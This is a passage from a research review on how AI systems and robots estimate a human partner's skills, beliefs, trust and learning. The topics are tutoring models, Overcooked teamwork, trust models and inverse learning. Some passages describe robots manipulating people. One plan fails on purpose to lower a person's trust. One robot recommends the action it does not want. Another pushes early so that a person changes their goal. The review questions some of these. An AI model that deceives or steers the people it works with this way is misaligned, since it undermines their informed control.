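By this measure, language models are clearly ahead on conversations. Their accuracy, the share of replies predicted correctly, is less impressive. On CoMTA the language model reached 58.0%, and always predicting a correct reply would have scored 57.8%. On MathDial it reached 68.4%, against 52.6% for always predicting the more common outcome. But the MathDial students were simulated, and Scarlatos and colleagues themselves doubt that simulated students behave like real ones. On the same data, Bayesian knowledge tracing had a higher AUC than all five neural networks that did not use the text. Huang and colleagues reached 64.3% accuracy on QATD2k. Including difficulty in the model improved AUC by less than one percentage point on either of their datasets, so its main benefit is an estimate that people can interpret.

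The ranking reverses on ASSISTments, probably because there was little text for the language model to use. Its input was numbered quiz items, skill names and marks, without the wording of any question or answer. Before fine-tuning, its AUC was only 69%. Fine-tuning took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while the deep knowledge tracing model trained in 51 seconds on a much cheaper one. Hooshyar and colleagues recommend using a dedicated learner model to track the student and a language model to write the explanations. Their results support this for records like these, although they tested only one small language model.

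They also checked how often each estimate moved against the latest answer, such as falling after a correct one. This happened in 41% of updates with deep knowledge tracing, 45% with the fine-tuned language model and 50% without fine-tuning. They count every such move as an error, but some may be legitimate. In the Bayesian example, a wrong answer raises any estimate below 0.23, because the student may have learned from the attempt.

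It is difficult to tell whether a rising estimate reflects real learning. In one QATD2k conversation about a bar divided into four boxes, the student answered only one of five questions correctly, yet the student's estimated ability rose from 0.224 to 0.628. Huang and colleagues interpret this as gradual learning under the tutor's guidance. They also point out that their estimates for the three most common skills rise smoothly with practice, as theories of learning predict, but an estimate that simply went up with every exchange would produce the same curve. When Scarlatos and colleagues plotted their estimates for 15 common skills in CoMTA, five rose, five fell and five hardly changed.

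All three studies evaluate a model by how well it predicts a student's next answer. In a tutoring conversation, that answer usually follows a prompt or a hint, so a model can do well by predicting assisted performance. Testing whether its estimates reflect unassisted skill would require following students after the conversation ends. Scarlatos and colleagues knew of no large open dataset that tracked the same student across tutoring conversations.

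### Estimating what a partner can do

An AI working with an unfamiliar partner also has to estimate that partner's skills, but from behaviour during tasks instead of answers to quiz questions. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, these include handling onions, chopping and delivering dishes. After each task, the AI samples many possible lists and simulates how the team would have behaved under each. It keeps the lists whose simulations resemble what happened, then averages them to estimate each capability.

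The formal model is a static user model: it assumes that capabilities stay the same from task to task. In an additional experiment, a simulated partner switched abruptly to a different set of capabilities after five tasks, and the AI's error later fell to about 10% of the list, so the method can recover from a change. But it has no learning rule, so the AI can't predict that practice will add a capability or choose a task to help add one. Its estimate would also tend to lag behind a steadily improving partner, as a fixed personal profile does.

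The study also included 15 human players, but their limitations were restrictions set by the game, such as a ban on picking up tomatoes, which practice could not remove. Even an improved version of the method, which allows for several ways of playing, got between 27% and 39% of the capabilities wrong. A real beginner might leave the chopping to the AI because they can't chop, because they would rather do something else, or because the AI got there first. If the AI wrongly concludes that they can't chop and takes over, they won't get the chance to show that they can, so the mistake will go uncorrected.

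## Tracking beliefs, trust and adaptation to the AI

A cook who leaves the chopping to an AI may know how to chop but think the knife is in the dishwasher, or expect the AI to do the job. Such beliefs about the world or the AI can change within minutes. To track them, the AI has to make an assumption about how much a surprise changes what a person believes.

### Three ways to respond to a surprise

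The newcomer at the robot arm, who corrects half of their error after each attempt, is a gradient learner. Such a person shifts their belief in whichever direction would have made the latest observation less surprising, and shifts it further when the error is larger. For the arm, the rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η · (r − θ(t))

where r is the response they have just seen, in cm per unit, and η (eta) is the step size, here 0.5.

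A threshold learner follows the same rule but ignores any difference between the expected and actual response that falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, their θ falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 and then stays there, because 0.475 is only 0.075 from the arm's true response of 0.4. They continue to stop about 1.6 cm short of the cup however long they practise.

A Bayesian learner spreads their belief over many possible values of θ and reweights those values after each observation:

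new weight of θ ∝ P(observation | θ) · old weight of θ

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the newcomer's first guess counts as much as one observation. In the simplest version of the model, their average belief is then the average of that guess and everything they have seen, which gives 0.7 after one attempt, 0.6 after two and 0.55 after three. Their belief changes less with each attempt, even while it is still far from correct.

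Suppose also that after 20 attempts an engineer repairs the arm, so that it moves 1 cm per unit and the right command becomes 10. The last column shows each learner's next command after one attempt with the repaired arm.

| Learner | First five commands | Command after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10, 14.3, 18.2, 21.1, 22.9 | 14.3 |
| Threshold | 10, 14.3, 18.2, 21.1, 21.1 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian | 10, 14.3, 16.7, 18.2, 19.2 | 22.0 |

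The learners' first two commands are identical, so an AI could not use them to tell the learners apart. A threshold learner can be identified because they level off at the wrong value. A Bayesian learner hardly reacts to the repair, because 20 earlier attempts outweigh one new one. The order of events also affects a gradient learner. If the arm responds at 0.4 and then at 0.8, a gradient learner who starts at 1 ends at 0.75, and the opposite order leaves them at 0.65. The Bayesian learner ends at 0.73 either way. These tests can fail, though, because a Bayesian who suspects that the arm might change will discount old attempts and can look much like a gradient learner.

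Tian and colleagues simulated all three kinds of learner, partly to check whether their method could recover a learning rule from behaviour. In one set of simulations, they rewarded a robot for correcting a simulated person's model of the robot's physics while intervening as little as possible. They tried gradient and threshold learners on two tasks, and in three of the four combinations the robot stopped intervening once the person's model was good enough. In the fourth, which paired the threshold learner with the robot arm task, the remaining errors were too small for the person to learn from, so the robot had to keep exerting effort.

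Tian and colleagues cite cognitive science research that finds human reasoning compatible with both Bayesian and gradient-like learning, and also finds biases that fit neither.

### What a teammate could have seen

Each attempt in the arm task shows the person how wrong they were, but a person in a house can hold a false belief about an object's location all day if they don't enter the right room. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a robot system that uses what a person could have seen to infer where they think each object is.

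The robot keeps two maps, one with its own estimate of where the objects are and one of where the person presumably thinks they are. Both start as a map of the tidy house. When the robot's camera detects the person, the software estimates which way the person is facing from their hips and shoulders, and finds the objects within their field of view that no wall hides. It also estimates the person's route since the last sighting and adds the objects they would have passed. It then updates the person's map with the positions of these objects on the robot's map, on the assumption that the person learns the location of every object that comes into view.

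Kolb and colleagues tested this in a simulated household. A person leaves the house tidy, returns to find most of the objects moved, and walks through the rooms for about a minute while the robot follows. The robot's estimate of where the person believed an object to be was off by 0.36 m on average. Giving the robot perfect object detection and perfect knowledge of the person's pose and path did not reduce this error, and inaccuracies in the simulator accounted for more than a third of it. The robot's error was well below the person's own error about where objects were, so its estimate was better than assuming that the person knew where everything was.

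The robot could then tell the person about misplaced objects they would need for an activity such as cooking. A language model chose which objects were relevant but did not infer what the person believed. When it considered the objects one at a time and reasoned before answering, 77% of the objects it flagged were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant ones. When it was given the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of those it flagged were relevant.

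All these figures depend on a simulated person who noticed everything in view and matched objects to memories by the same procedure as the robot. Real people can look straight at a crowded shelf and miss the scissors, so the figures are better evidence about how well the robot works out what a person can see than about how well it works out what they believe. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but only as a demonstration.

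### Trust as a state that moves

Beliefs about an AI can use the same machinery, with the AI's own performance as the evidence. In the trust model of Chen and colleagues, θ is a person's trust in a robot on a scale from 1 to 7, and the learning rule is

θ(t+1) ~ Normal(a · θ(t) + b, σ)

The next level of trust follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the current level. The parameters a, b and σ depend on whether the robot just succeeded, the robot failed, or the person stepped in.

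To estimate these numbers, Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people who watched videos of a robot clearing a table. For each object, participants chose whether to let the robot continue or to pick it up themselves, and then rated their trust. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with larger losses among people who had trusted the robot more. When participants stepped in, their trust stayed level or fell slightly. This makes sense because they didn't see whether the robot would have dropped the object.

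Trust affects behaviour through p, the person's estimate of the probability that the robot will succeed with a particular object. The team gets 3 points if the robot clears the wine glass and loses 9 if the robot breaks it. For a plastic bottle, the scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure. Stepping in always scores 0. Letting the robot take the glass therefore has an expected score of 3p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. Under the noisily rational choice rule with β = 1, a person with p = 0.5 lets the robot take the bottle 62% of the time and the glass only 5% of the time. At p = 0.9, they let it take the glass 86% of the time.

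A robot that planned with this model cleared the bottles first and the glass last. The comparison robot ignored trust and began with the glass, which was worth the most. Both robots succeeded at everything they attempted. When the robot planned around trust, people intervened for the glass 31% less often in an online study with 201 participants and 71% less often in a laboratory study with 20 participants and a real robot. Team scores were also significantly higher in both studies.

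These results support starting with low-risk objects more clearly than they support tracking each person's trust. A robot that always took the bottles first, without estimating trust, might have done just as well, but neither study tested such a robot. The evidence that including trust in the model improves predictions is also modest. The model with trust fitted people's choices slightly better than a model without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it also had more parameters.

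High trust can also be a problem. Chen and colleagues computed a plan for a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time and could also fail on purpose. The robot first reaches for a can of fish to see whether the person steps in. If they don't, it infers that their trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that they will probably step in when it reaches for the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. No human participant experienced the deliberate failures. The robot could not speak, and one that could would do better to warn the person about the glass.

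A robot that correctly estimates a person's trust still needs to predict what that person will do when trust is low. *ToP-ToM* (2023), a paper on trust-aware robots, describes two models by Guo and colleagues. In both, people with high trust follow the robot's advice. People with low trust ignore the advice in one model and do the opposite in the other. The choice of model affects planning, because a robot that expects a person to do the opposite can get its preferred outcome by recommending the action it doesn't want.

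### One AI, several jobs

A single number is a crude measure of a person's trust in an AI that edits text, plans trips and answers questions about pictures. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested what beliefs about the AI people carry from one such task to the next. The subtitle mentions "controlled simulations", but the researchers simulated only the AI, and all the findings about beliefs come from 240 human participants.

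Each participant got ten questions on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on images, in random order. They either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's. The AI's scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. After every question, participants estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

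They partly carried their estimates over from one task to the next. Someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. The paper treats a complete reset as rational. That is debatable, since all the answers apparently came from one system, and a newcomer might reasonably use its record on grammar to judge its quality on other tasks. Either way, an AI that tracks trust probably needs a separate estimate for each task and some link between them.

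Within a task, people adjusted their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction but too slowly. At the start, participants said how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate, which showed how firmly they held it. If a person gives the AI a 50% chance of being right, and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen four answers, Bayes' rule moves them to 60% after one correct answer. Participants typically moved about half as far, to 55% in this example. A teammate model that assumed perfect Bayesian learning would therefore overestimate how quickly people regain confidence after an error.

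Participants' views of the AI and of themselves both affected what they delegated. In an analysis that included both, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The paper correctly calls beliefs about the AI the stronger influence, but the difference isn't large. An AI that tracks only how much people trust it will miss when a confident expert is reluctant to delegate.

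Estimating any of this without asking people is harder. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano et al., 2025), 21 people played chess with an AI partner. On each turn, the player either named a type of piece for the AI to move or moved a type the AI had named. In interviews, players said their choice of role depended partly on how capable they thought the AI was. A classifier that used their gaze and the state of the game predicted when they would swap roles with a score of 0.56, compared with 0.39 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

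### When to insist and when to yield

People also change their plans to fit the AI's. For example, a person and a robot carrying a table may try to turn it in opposite directions. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models this adaptation by giving each person an adaptability α, the probability that they switch to the robot's plan after a step on which the two disagree. Adaptability ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches straight away. In the model, people remember only the last few steps and use them to judge what the robot is doing.

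The robot cannot see α, so it has to infer it. Suppose α is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal odds. The robot turns its own way and the person declines to switch. A person with α = 0.9 declines 10% of the time and a person with α = 0.1 declines 90% of the time, so the probability that this person is the adaptable type falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The chance that they will switch if the robot insists again has fallen from 50% at the start to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

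Whether the robot should insist depends on how much would be gained if the person switched to its way. Suppose finishing the job the robot's way is worth 10 points, finishing it the person's way is worth 6, and each step of pulling against each other loses 1 point. Insisting for one more step is worthwhile if the chance of a switch, multiplied by the 4-point difference, exceeds 1. At the start the expected gain is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the robot should insist. After one refusal it is 0.18 × 4 = 0.72, so the robot should yield. If the robot's way were worth 20 points, the expected gain after the refusal would be 0.18 × 14 = 2.52, so the robot should insist a second time.

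*Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) recommends that a robot yield to a person who insists, because the person may lose trust in a robot that refuses and stop using it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), which summarizes several experiments, reports that teams performed significantly better when the robot inferred how willing the person was to adapt than when it simply adapted to the person. Many users switched to the robot's way of doing the task, and users rated their trust in the two kinds of robot about equally. The approach assumes that the robot's way is better, but a person who refuses to turn a table counter-clockwise may have seen something the robot missed.

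### Learning only what the robot reveals

Copying the robot's plan is an all-or-nothing form of adaptation. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studies people who adapt partially, seeing what goes wrong with one robot action and adjusting only to that action. In the task, a person puts cups in a bin while a robot picks up bottles. The robot may knock the bin off the table, and it can't lift the farther bottle while that bottle is full of water. The person knows neither fact at first. The team scores one point for each object that ends up in a bin.

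| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person only clears cups. After each round, they have a 0.9 probability of learning the row for the action the robot just took, and they learn nothing about the other rows. If the robot tries for both bottles in all three rounds, the expected score is 0 + 3.6 + 3.96, or about 7.6. If it goes for the nearest bottle every time, the expected score is about 6.8.

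A robot that assumed complete adaptation would expect the person to learn the whole table from any one action. It would start with the nearest bottle, which loses less in the first round, and then try for both, expecting to score about 8.6. But the first round would teach the person only to move the bin, so in the second round the robot would try to lift a full bottle and fail. Its real expected score is 4.6.

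In an experiment with 60 people, teams whose robot planned for partial adaptation scored 42% more than teams whose robot assumed complete adaptation. The gain was 52% when the experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do next and gave the robot their answers. The model was less accurate about how quickly people learned. By the second round, 73% of people in one group had learned to empty the bottle, compared with the predicted 90%, and some emptied it only because they had time to spare. Everyone in the group had learned by the third round.

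Nikolaidis and colleagues also proved that when the robot can tell whether the person has learned, it should do any teaching at the start. Once the person knows how to respond to some action, the robot should stick with the best action they know until the end. The reasoning is similar to that of Noti and colleagues in the medical example, where delaying a lesson had no benefit. The result also makes planning fast. If the robot can't tell whether the person has learned, it has to plan for three possibilities per action (not yet shown, possibly learned, certainly learned), which gives 59,049 combinations for ten actions.

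### Partners who adapt to each other

A robot and a person who adapt to each other at the same time can fail to coordinate, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. If each copies the other's last choice, they swap plans forever. To avoid this, the robot has to predict how the person will respond to its adjustment.

An interactive POMDP describes this problem formally. It extends the ordinary POMDP by adding to the hidden state a model of the other agent, including what that agent believes about the first. These models could nest without end, so researchers cut them off at a fixed level. A level-0 agent attends only to the task and has no model of its partner. A level-1 agent reasons about what a level-0 partner will do. A level-2 agent reasons about a level-1 partner, who is trying to predict what the agent will do.

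Solving such a problem exactly takes far too much computation. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) approximates a solution by training agents in stages to play the cooking game Overcooked. In its version of the game, two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking, and each salad needs an ingredient from each cook. The researchers first train level-1 cooks, by trial and error, to work with fixed level-0 cooks. They then freeze the level-1 cooks and train a level-2 agent to work with them. The agent is not told which partner it will get, so it has to learn from the partner's behaviour.

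The usual alternative is to let two agents train together, but they tend to develop private codes. One might pause by the sink to signal "lettuce", which means nothing to anyone else. The paper defines a signalling convention as a joint solution that relies on an arbitrary protocol, unrelated to the task, and fails with partners from every other solution. Its theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The level-0 agents are hand-designed and use no signalling conventions.
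2. Each later agent achieves the highest possible average score against at least two partners from the level below, drawn with equal probability, and some strategy exists that is optimal with every one of them.
3. The lower-level partners stay frozen while the new agent trains.

Under these assumptions, no agent at any level learns a signalling convention. The proof proceeds level by level. If one strategy is optimal with every partner, then any strategy with the highest average score must also be optimal with every partner. An agent that relied on a private code would fail because none of its partners know the code. The new agent's partners at the next level also have no codes, so the same argument applies.

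The conclusion follows fairly directly from the second assumption, which is also the hardest to satisfy in practice. Training rarely finds the best possible strategy, and the paper's trained agents sometimes failed. The theorem also does not cover whether a person would find the agent easy to work with.

In the experiments, agents that had trained together succeeded in every game with their own partner but in only 19% of games with a new one. The success rate of agents from nested training fell far less with new partners. The next table compares success rates after each design's original training, which used fixed partners, with those after nested training. The partners in these tests were adaptive level-1 agents that the tested agents had not encountered in training.

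| Agent design | Original training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every design improved, and three of the older ones overtook the paper's own. The benefit therefore comes mainly from practising with partners who adapt, whatever the agent's internal design. But the unfamiliar partners came from the same training procedure, with different random starting points, so they were probably not very different from the familiar ones.

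Nested training also produced a division of roles that nobody had programmed. Level-1 cooks learned to wait until their partner had committed to a salad. The level-2 agent, which had practised with cooks who wait, learned to commit first, and did so in 80% of games. When partners could make only some of the salads, it would pick up one ingredient, hold it and see how they reacted.

In a study, 25 people each played ten games with the NestRL agent and ten with PACE in its original form. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. The success rate rose over successive games with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and participants rated NestRL as more adaptive. It is less clear why NestRL did better, but it may be mostly because it took the lead, since a person can easily follow a partner who commits early. The study did not test this with an agent that chose one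 salad and stuck to it.

### The limits of cooperating with anyone

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every possible partner in a repeated matrix game, in which both players choose an action each round and a table gives the score. This holds even if the partner is certain to cooperate with an agent that plays some fixed strategy.

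Two imaginary partners illustrate the difficulty. One cooperates with anyone who always chooses potatoes, but stops permanently if they ever choose lettuce. The other does the reverse. Either would work well with a teammate who always made the choice it prefers, but an AI that doesn't know which partner it has may lose that partner's cooperation with its first choice, and nothing it learns afterwards will restore it.

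Few people are that unforgiving, so the result mainly shows that an AI must assume something about how its partner adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek discuss assuming that partners adapt only rationally. Nested training assumes that partners reason at level 1, though Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues acknowledge that real people are sometimes irrational and may not reason recursively at all.

Their user study can't settle this, because a person who waits to see what the other cook picks up and then follows may have no opinion about what the AI is thinking. In the delegation experiment, people brought expectations from an unrelated task and revised them at half the Bayesian rate. The simulated cooks were not designed to do either. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues plan to add training partners modelled on human behaviour, which would need data on how people adapt.

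## Inferring how a person learns from what they do

The gradient, threshold and Bayesian learners described above had known learning rules. An AI working with a real person doesn't know the person's learning rule or the belief it updates. It has to infer both the rule and the changing state θ by observing only what the person does and what happens next.

### One set of commands, two explanations

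Suppose a device moves half as far as its user commands, so its true response is 0.5. The user at first believes it moves the full distance (θ = 1), and each try halves the error in their estimate θ. Every try starts from the same place, and the user wants to move the device one unit, so they command 1/θ. Their first four commands are 1, 1.33, 1.6 and 1.78.

An observer who knows the target can run this calculation backwards. Dividing one unit by each command gives θ values of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, which are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 above the true response. Each error is half the one before, so the learning rate is 0.5 and the fifth command should be 1.88.

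Real commands are less exact. If the user's hand had slipped and the second command had been 1.5, the first two tries would have implied a learning rate of 0.67. The observer can average out slips like this by watching more tries, but more tries won't show whether the user is learning about the device at all. Perhaps they have known all along that it moves half as far as commanded, but aim for only half of the distance at first because they are afraid of overshooting, then grow bolder.

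| Try | Command | Believed response, if the user is learning | Distance aimed for, if the user is growing bolder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.5625 | 0.89 |

The learner and the cautious user give identical commands, and if both patterns continue, their next commands will also be identical. But the learner needs information about the device, while the cautious user might prefer a soft stop at the target.

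An experiment could distinguish the learner from the cautious user. If the observer hid the device's movement for a few tries, the learner would have nothing to learn from and should keep commanding 1.78, while the cautious user might continue to get bolder. The observer could also set a task in which overshooting does no harm. Ordinary recordings rarely include such tests.

### What choices can reveal about a learner

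Choices between options raise the same difficulty, because the noisily rational rule multiplies β by the person's score for each option, and behaviour depends only on the product. Suppose someone picks the better of two tools 62% of the time in the first week, 73% in the second and 88% in the third. They may be learning how good the better tool is, so that the gap between the two tools' scores grows from 0.5 to 1 to 2 while β stays at 1. Or the gap may have stayed at 1 while β grew from 0.5 to 1 to 2, because the person became less careless or less curious about the other tool. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) describes both kinds of model, one whose randomness follows a schedule and one with a learning rate.

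A switch from preferring the worse tool to preferring the better one would be stronger evidence of learning, because a rising β would only have made the person choose the worse tool more consistently.

How much an observer can infer about a learner depends on what it assumes about them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a person whose true reward function is fixed and who gradually learns to act well under it. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero, it can find the best action by copying the person's latest choice. Under that assumption, however, no method can reliably determine how much better that action is than the others.

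The observer can learn much more if it can also assume that the person's estimates converge to the truth and that their choices follow the noisily rational rule with a fixed and known β. When the person chooses repeatedly among the same options, the observer can eventually infer the reward of every option, up to a constant added to all of them, from how often the person chooses each one. The assumption about β is essential because a β that rises over time could itself describe someone who explores less and less.

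Varied situations can help too. One agent's behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for a simple class of control problems, watching two agents with the same reward can narrow these to one if the agents face sufficiently different physics or discount the future differently. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the physics each agent plans with. Someone observing a learner doesn't know this, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

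According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 result shows that sufficiently varied environments can make an inferred reward usable in a new environment even when the reward remains ambiguous. Such a reward is enough to predict behaviour, but not to decide whether the user of the half-speed device needs information or a soft stop.

Some methods infer a learner's reward by treating the way the learner updates as known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes a particular gradient rule with a known learning rate. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the parameters of the learner's policy at each stage, which is possible with software but not with a person. For an AI teammate, it is often more useful to treat the reward as known and infer how the person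 learns, since the teammate may already know what the person is trying to do.

### Fitting a learning rule to demonstrations

Earlier work on human learning usually fixed the form of the learning rule in advance. *Modeling Sensorimotor Learning with Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cheng and Sabes, 2006) examined linear rules for how people's movements change from trial to trial. Robotics papers assumed Bayesian updating of goals or a linear rule for trust. Tian and colleagues instead try to learn the rule, including its form, from recordings of people using a robot for the first time.

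Their method looks for the rule that makes the recorded actions most likely:

maximize Σ log P(a(t) | x(t), θ(t)) over w and θ(0)

subject to θ(t+1) = f_w(θ(0), everything seen and done so far)

Here w is the list of adjustable numbers in the learning rule, P is the noisily rational choice rule, and a and x are the action and the situation, as before. The sum is over every step of every recording.

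With the half-speed device, w would be a single learning rate. A rate of 0.25 would take θ from 1 to 0.875, 0.78 and 0.71, predicting commands of 1, 1.14, 1.28 and 1.41. A rate of 0.5 predicts the commands the user gave, so it has a higher likelihood. The search doesn't require observing θ, because it scores each rule by how well it predicts the user's actions.

This search is intractable in general. Calculating the probability of one action requires the score Q for every action the person could have taken. Because Q includes later consequences, computing it means solving a whole planning problem as the person sees it. θ changes at every step, so a recording of 100 steps contains 100 different planning problems, and every adjustment to w creates 100 more. When actions are continuous, the choice rule's denominator becomes an integral. Finding which way to adjust w also requires calculating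 how the solution of each planning problem would change if θ changed slightly.

Tian and colleagues make the problem manageable with a linear-quadratic approximation. They assume that the person thinks of the physics as linear:

next x = A·x + B·a

They also assume that the person's reward is quadratic:

reward = −xᵀQx − aᵀRa

In this formula, x measures how far the situation is from the person's target. The first term penalizes that distance and the second penalizes effort, and the matrices Q and R set how much each matters (this Q is different from the score in the choice rule). The standard Riccati equation gives the long-run cost of being in each situation, and the best action is a fixed multiple of x. Under the noisily rational rule, the person's actions then follow a bell curve centred on that best action. The solution also has known derivatives, so the computer can adjust w by following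 the gradient.

The contents of θ depend on the task. If the person is learning the physics, θ contains A and B. If their preferences are changing, it contains Q and R. If their goal is changing, it contains the target.

The half-speed device is a one-dimensional case. If effort doesn't matter, the best command for a target one unit away is 1/θ, as before. If effort and distance matter equally, a person who believes the response is 1 commands 0.62 for each unit of distance, and one who believes it is 0.5 commands 0.78. But a person who believes the response is 1 and minds effort only 36% as much also commands 0.78. Commands are proportional to distance, so watching reaches of different lengths wouldn't distinguish the last two people, and in this case even the scatter around their average command is the same. The modeller therefore has to fix part of the model. In their tasks about physics,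 Tian and colleagues take the person's objective as given and use θ only for what the person believes about the robot.

The learning rule is a transformer, a type of neural network that can draw on every earlier item in a sequence. At each step it receives the situation, the person's action and the resulting situation, and it outputs the person's next θ. It can imitate gradient learning, thresholds or a rule that no psychologist has described, but nobody can work out the rule by inspecting its weights.

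### Planning with the person's mind in the state

Once the robot has a learning rule, it can treat θ as part of the state, so Tian and colleagues define an MDP whose state is the pair (x, θ). When the robot acts, the choice rule predicts what the person will do, the physics determines the next x, and the fitted learning rule determines the next θ. A robot that maximizes reward in this MDP will change the person's beliefs whenever doing so increases its long-term reward. Tian and colleagues compute the robot's policy by trial and error on interactions simulated with the model.

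The robot plans with an MDP rather than a POMDP, so it treats its estimate of θ as correct. It therefore has no reason to act just to find out what the person believes, as an observer would by hiding the device's movement.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) adds a person's momentary responses and lasting changes to the state, representing them separately so that the robot can take both into account. For example, when an autonomous car merges in front of a driver, the driver may briefly slow down and drive defensively. If the car does this repeatedly, the driver may become aggressive.

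Tian and colleagues first tested their method on the simulated gradient and threshold learners described earlier, whose true θ they knew. The two tasks were keeping a lunar lander upright and steering a robot arm with a motor that lagged in one direction. They collected 50 demonstrations for each task, with random robot actions so that the simulated people had varied experiences. As training went on, the fitted rule assigned the recorded actions higher probability and predicted θ more accurately. A robot that taught with the fitted rule did about as well as one that used the true rule. The robot using the fitted rule corrected the simulated person's beliefs significantly faster than practice alone or random interference did.

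These simulated people had quadratic rewards and chose their actions by the rule that the method assumes. The tests are therefore good evidence that the method can recover an unfamiliar learning rule when the rest of the model is right. They don't show how well it works for someone who chooses actions differently.

In other simulations, the person understood the arm but wanted something that would not work. In one, they steered an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one was empty enough. In another, they reached for a cup in a straight line, although the robot knew that grasps from directly above succeeded more often. The robot earned reward for completing the task its own way while intervening as little as possible, but none for changing the person's mind.

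A robot that planned with the learning rule pushed hard at the start. The simulated person came to accept its choice, and the robot then had little left to do. A robot that planned as if people never change had no reason to push hard early. It worked against the person for a while, kept incurring penalties, and ended up carrying out the person's commands. This was sensible given its assumption, since resisting someone who will never change brings penalties and no benefit.

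Both simulations assume that the robot knows what is best. Even if it is right about the trays, that doesn't settle whether a robot should change what people want.

### Teaching by exaggeration

As in the example of the newcomer's arm, an AI that shares control can speed up learning by making a device seem less responsive than it is. With the half-speed device, it can correct the user's belief in a single try. Suppose α is 0.5 and the user's first command is 1. If the AI sends −1, the commands cancel out and the device stays still. The user sees a response of 0 and moves their belief halfway from 1 to 0, reaching the correct value of 0.5. On the next try they command 2, the AI sends the same, and the device reaches the target. If they had practised alone, their belief would still have been 0.5625 after three tries.

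Tian and colleagues did not program their robot to exaggerate, but its planner arrived at the same tactic in a study with real people.

Participants steered a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, and tried to reach four goals on a table in a diamond pattern. Software gave the arm a bias, a steady drift in one of two directions. Twelve people first practised without assistance, and the learning rule was derived from their recordings. Ten others then took the test. Each used an arm with one bias alongside the teaching robot and an arm with the other bias alone, in varying order. Between the two, they did a familiarization round to reset their expectations. They made three attempts of about a minute in each condition.

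Tian and colleagues could not observe anyone's real θ, so they measured how far each command was from the best command under the arm's true physics. Commands were closer to optimal under active teaching (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). Early on, the teaching robot pushed the arm further off course in the direction of the bias. Later, the robot's actions and the person's became more aligned, and the arm's path was closer to the intended one than at the same point in solo practice.

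Participants' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.689), nor did their ratings of how well they understood the arm (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference.

The improvement in commands is evidence that the robot influenced participants, but weaker evidence that they learned. The study measured commands while the teaching robot was still active, and reports no later test without it. Someone who sees the arm veer left will steer right, whether or not they have learned anything about the arm. If people correct more firmly when the arm drifts further, their commands may move closer to the best one without any learning. The study also had few participants, all with technical backgrounds.

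The study also compared teaching only with no teaching. A robot that had no model of the person and exaggerated the bias for the first 20 seconds might have done as well. The learning rule came from people who had practised alone, so it had to predict how participants would react to distortions that nobody in its training data had seen. Those predictions may have been good, since participants improved, but the study couldn't test them.

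### When the rule doesn't fit the person

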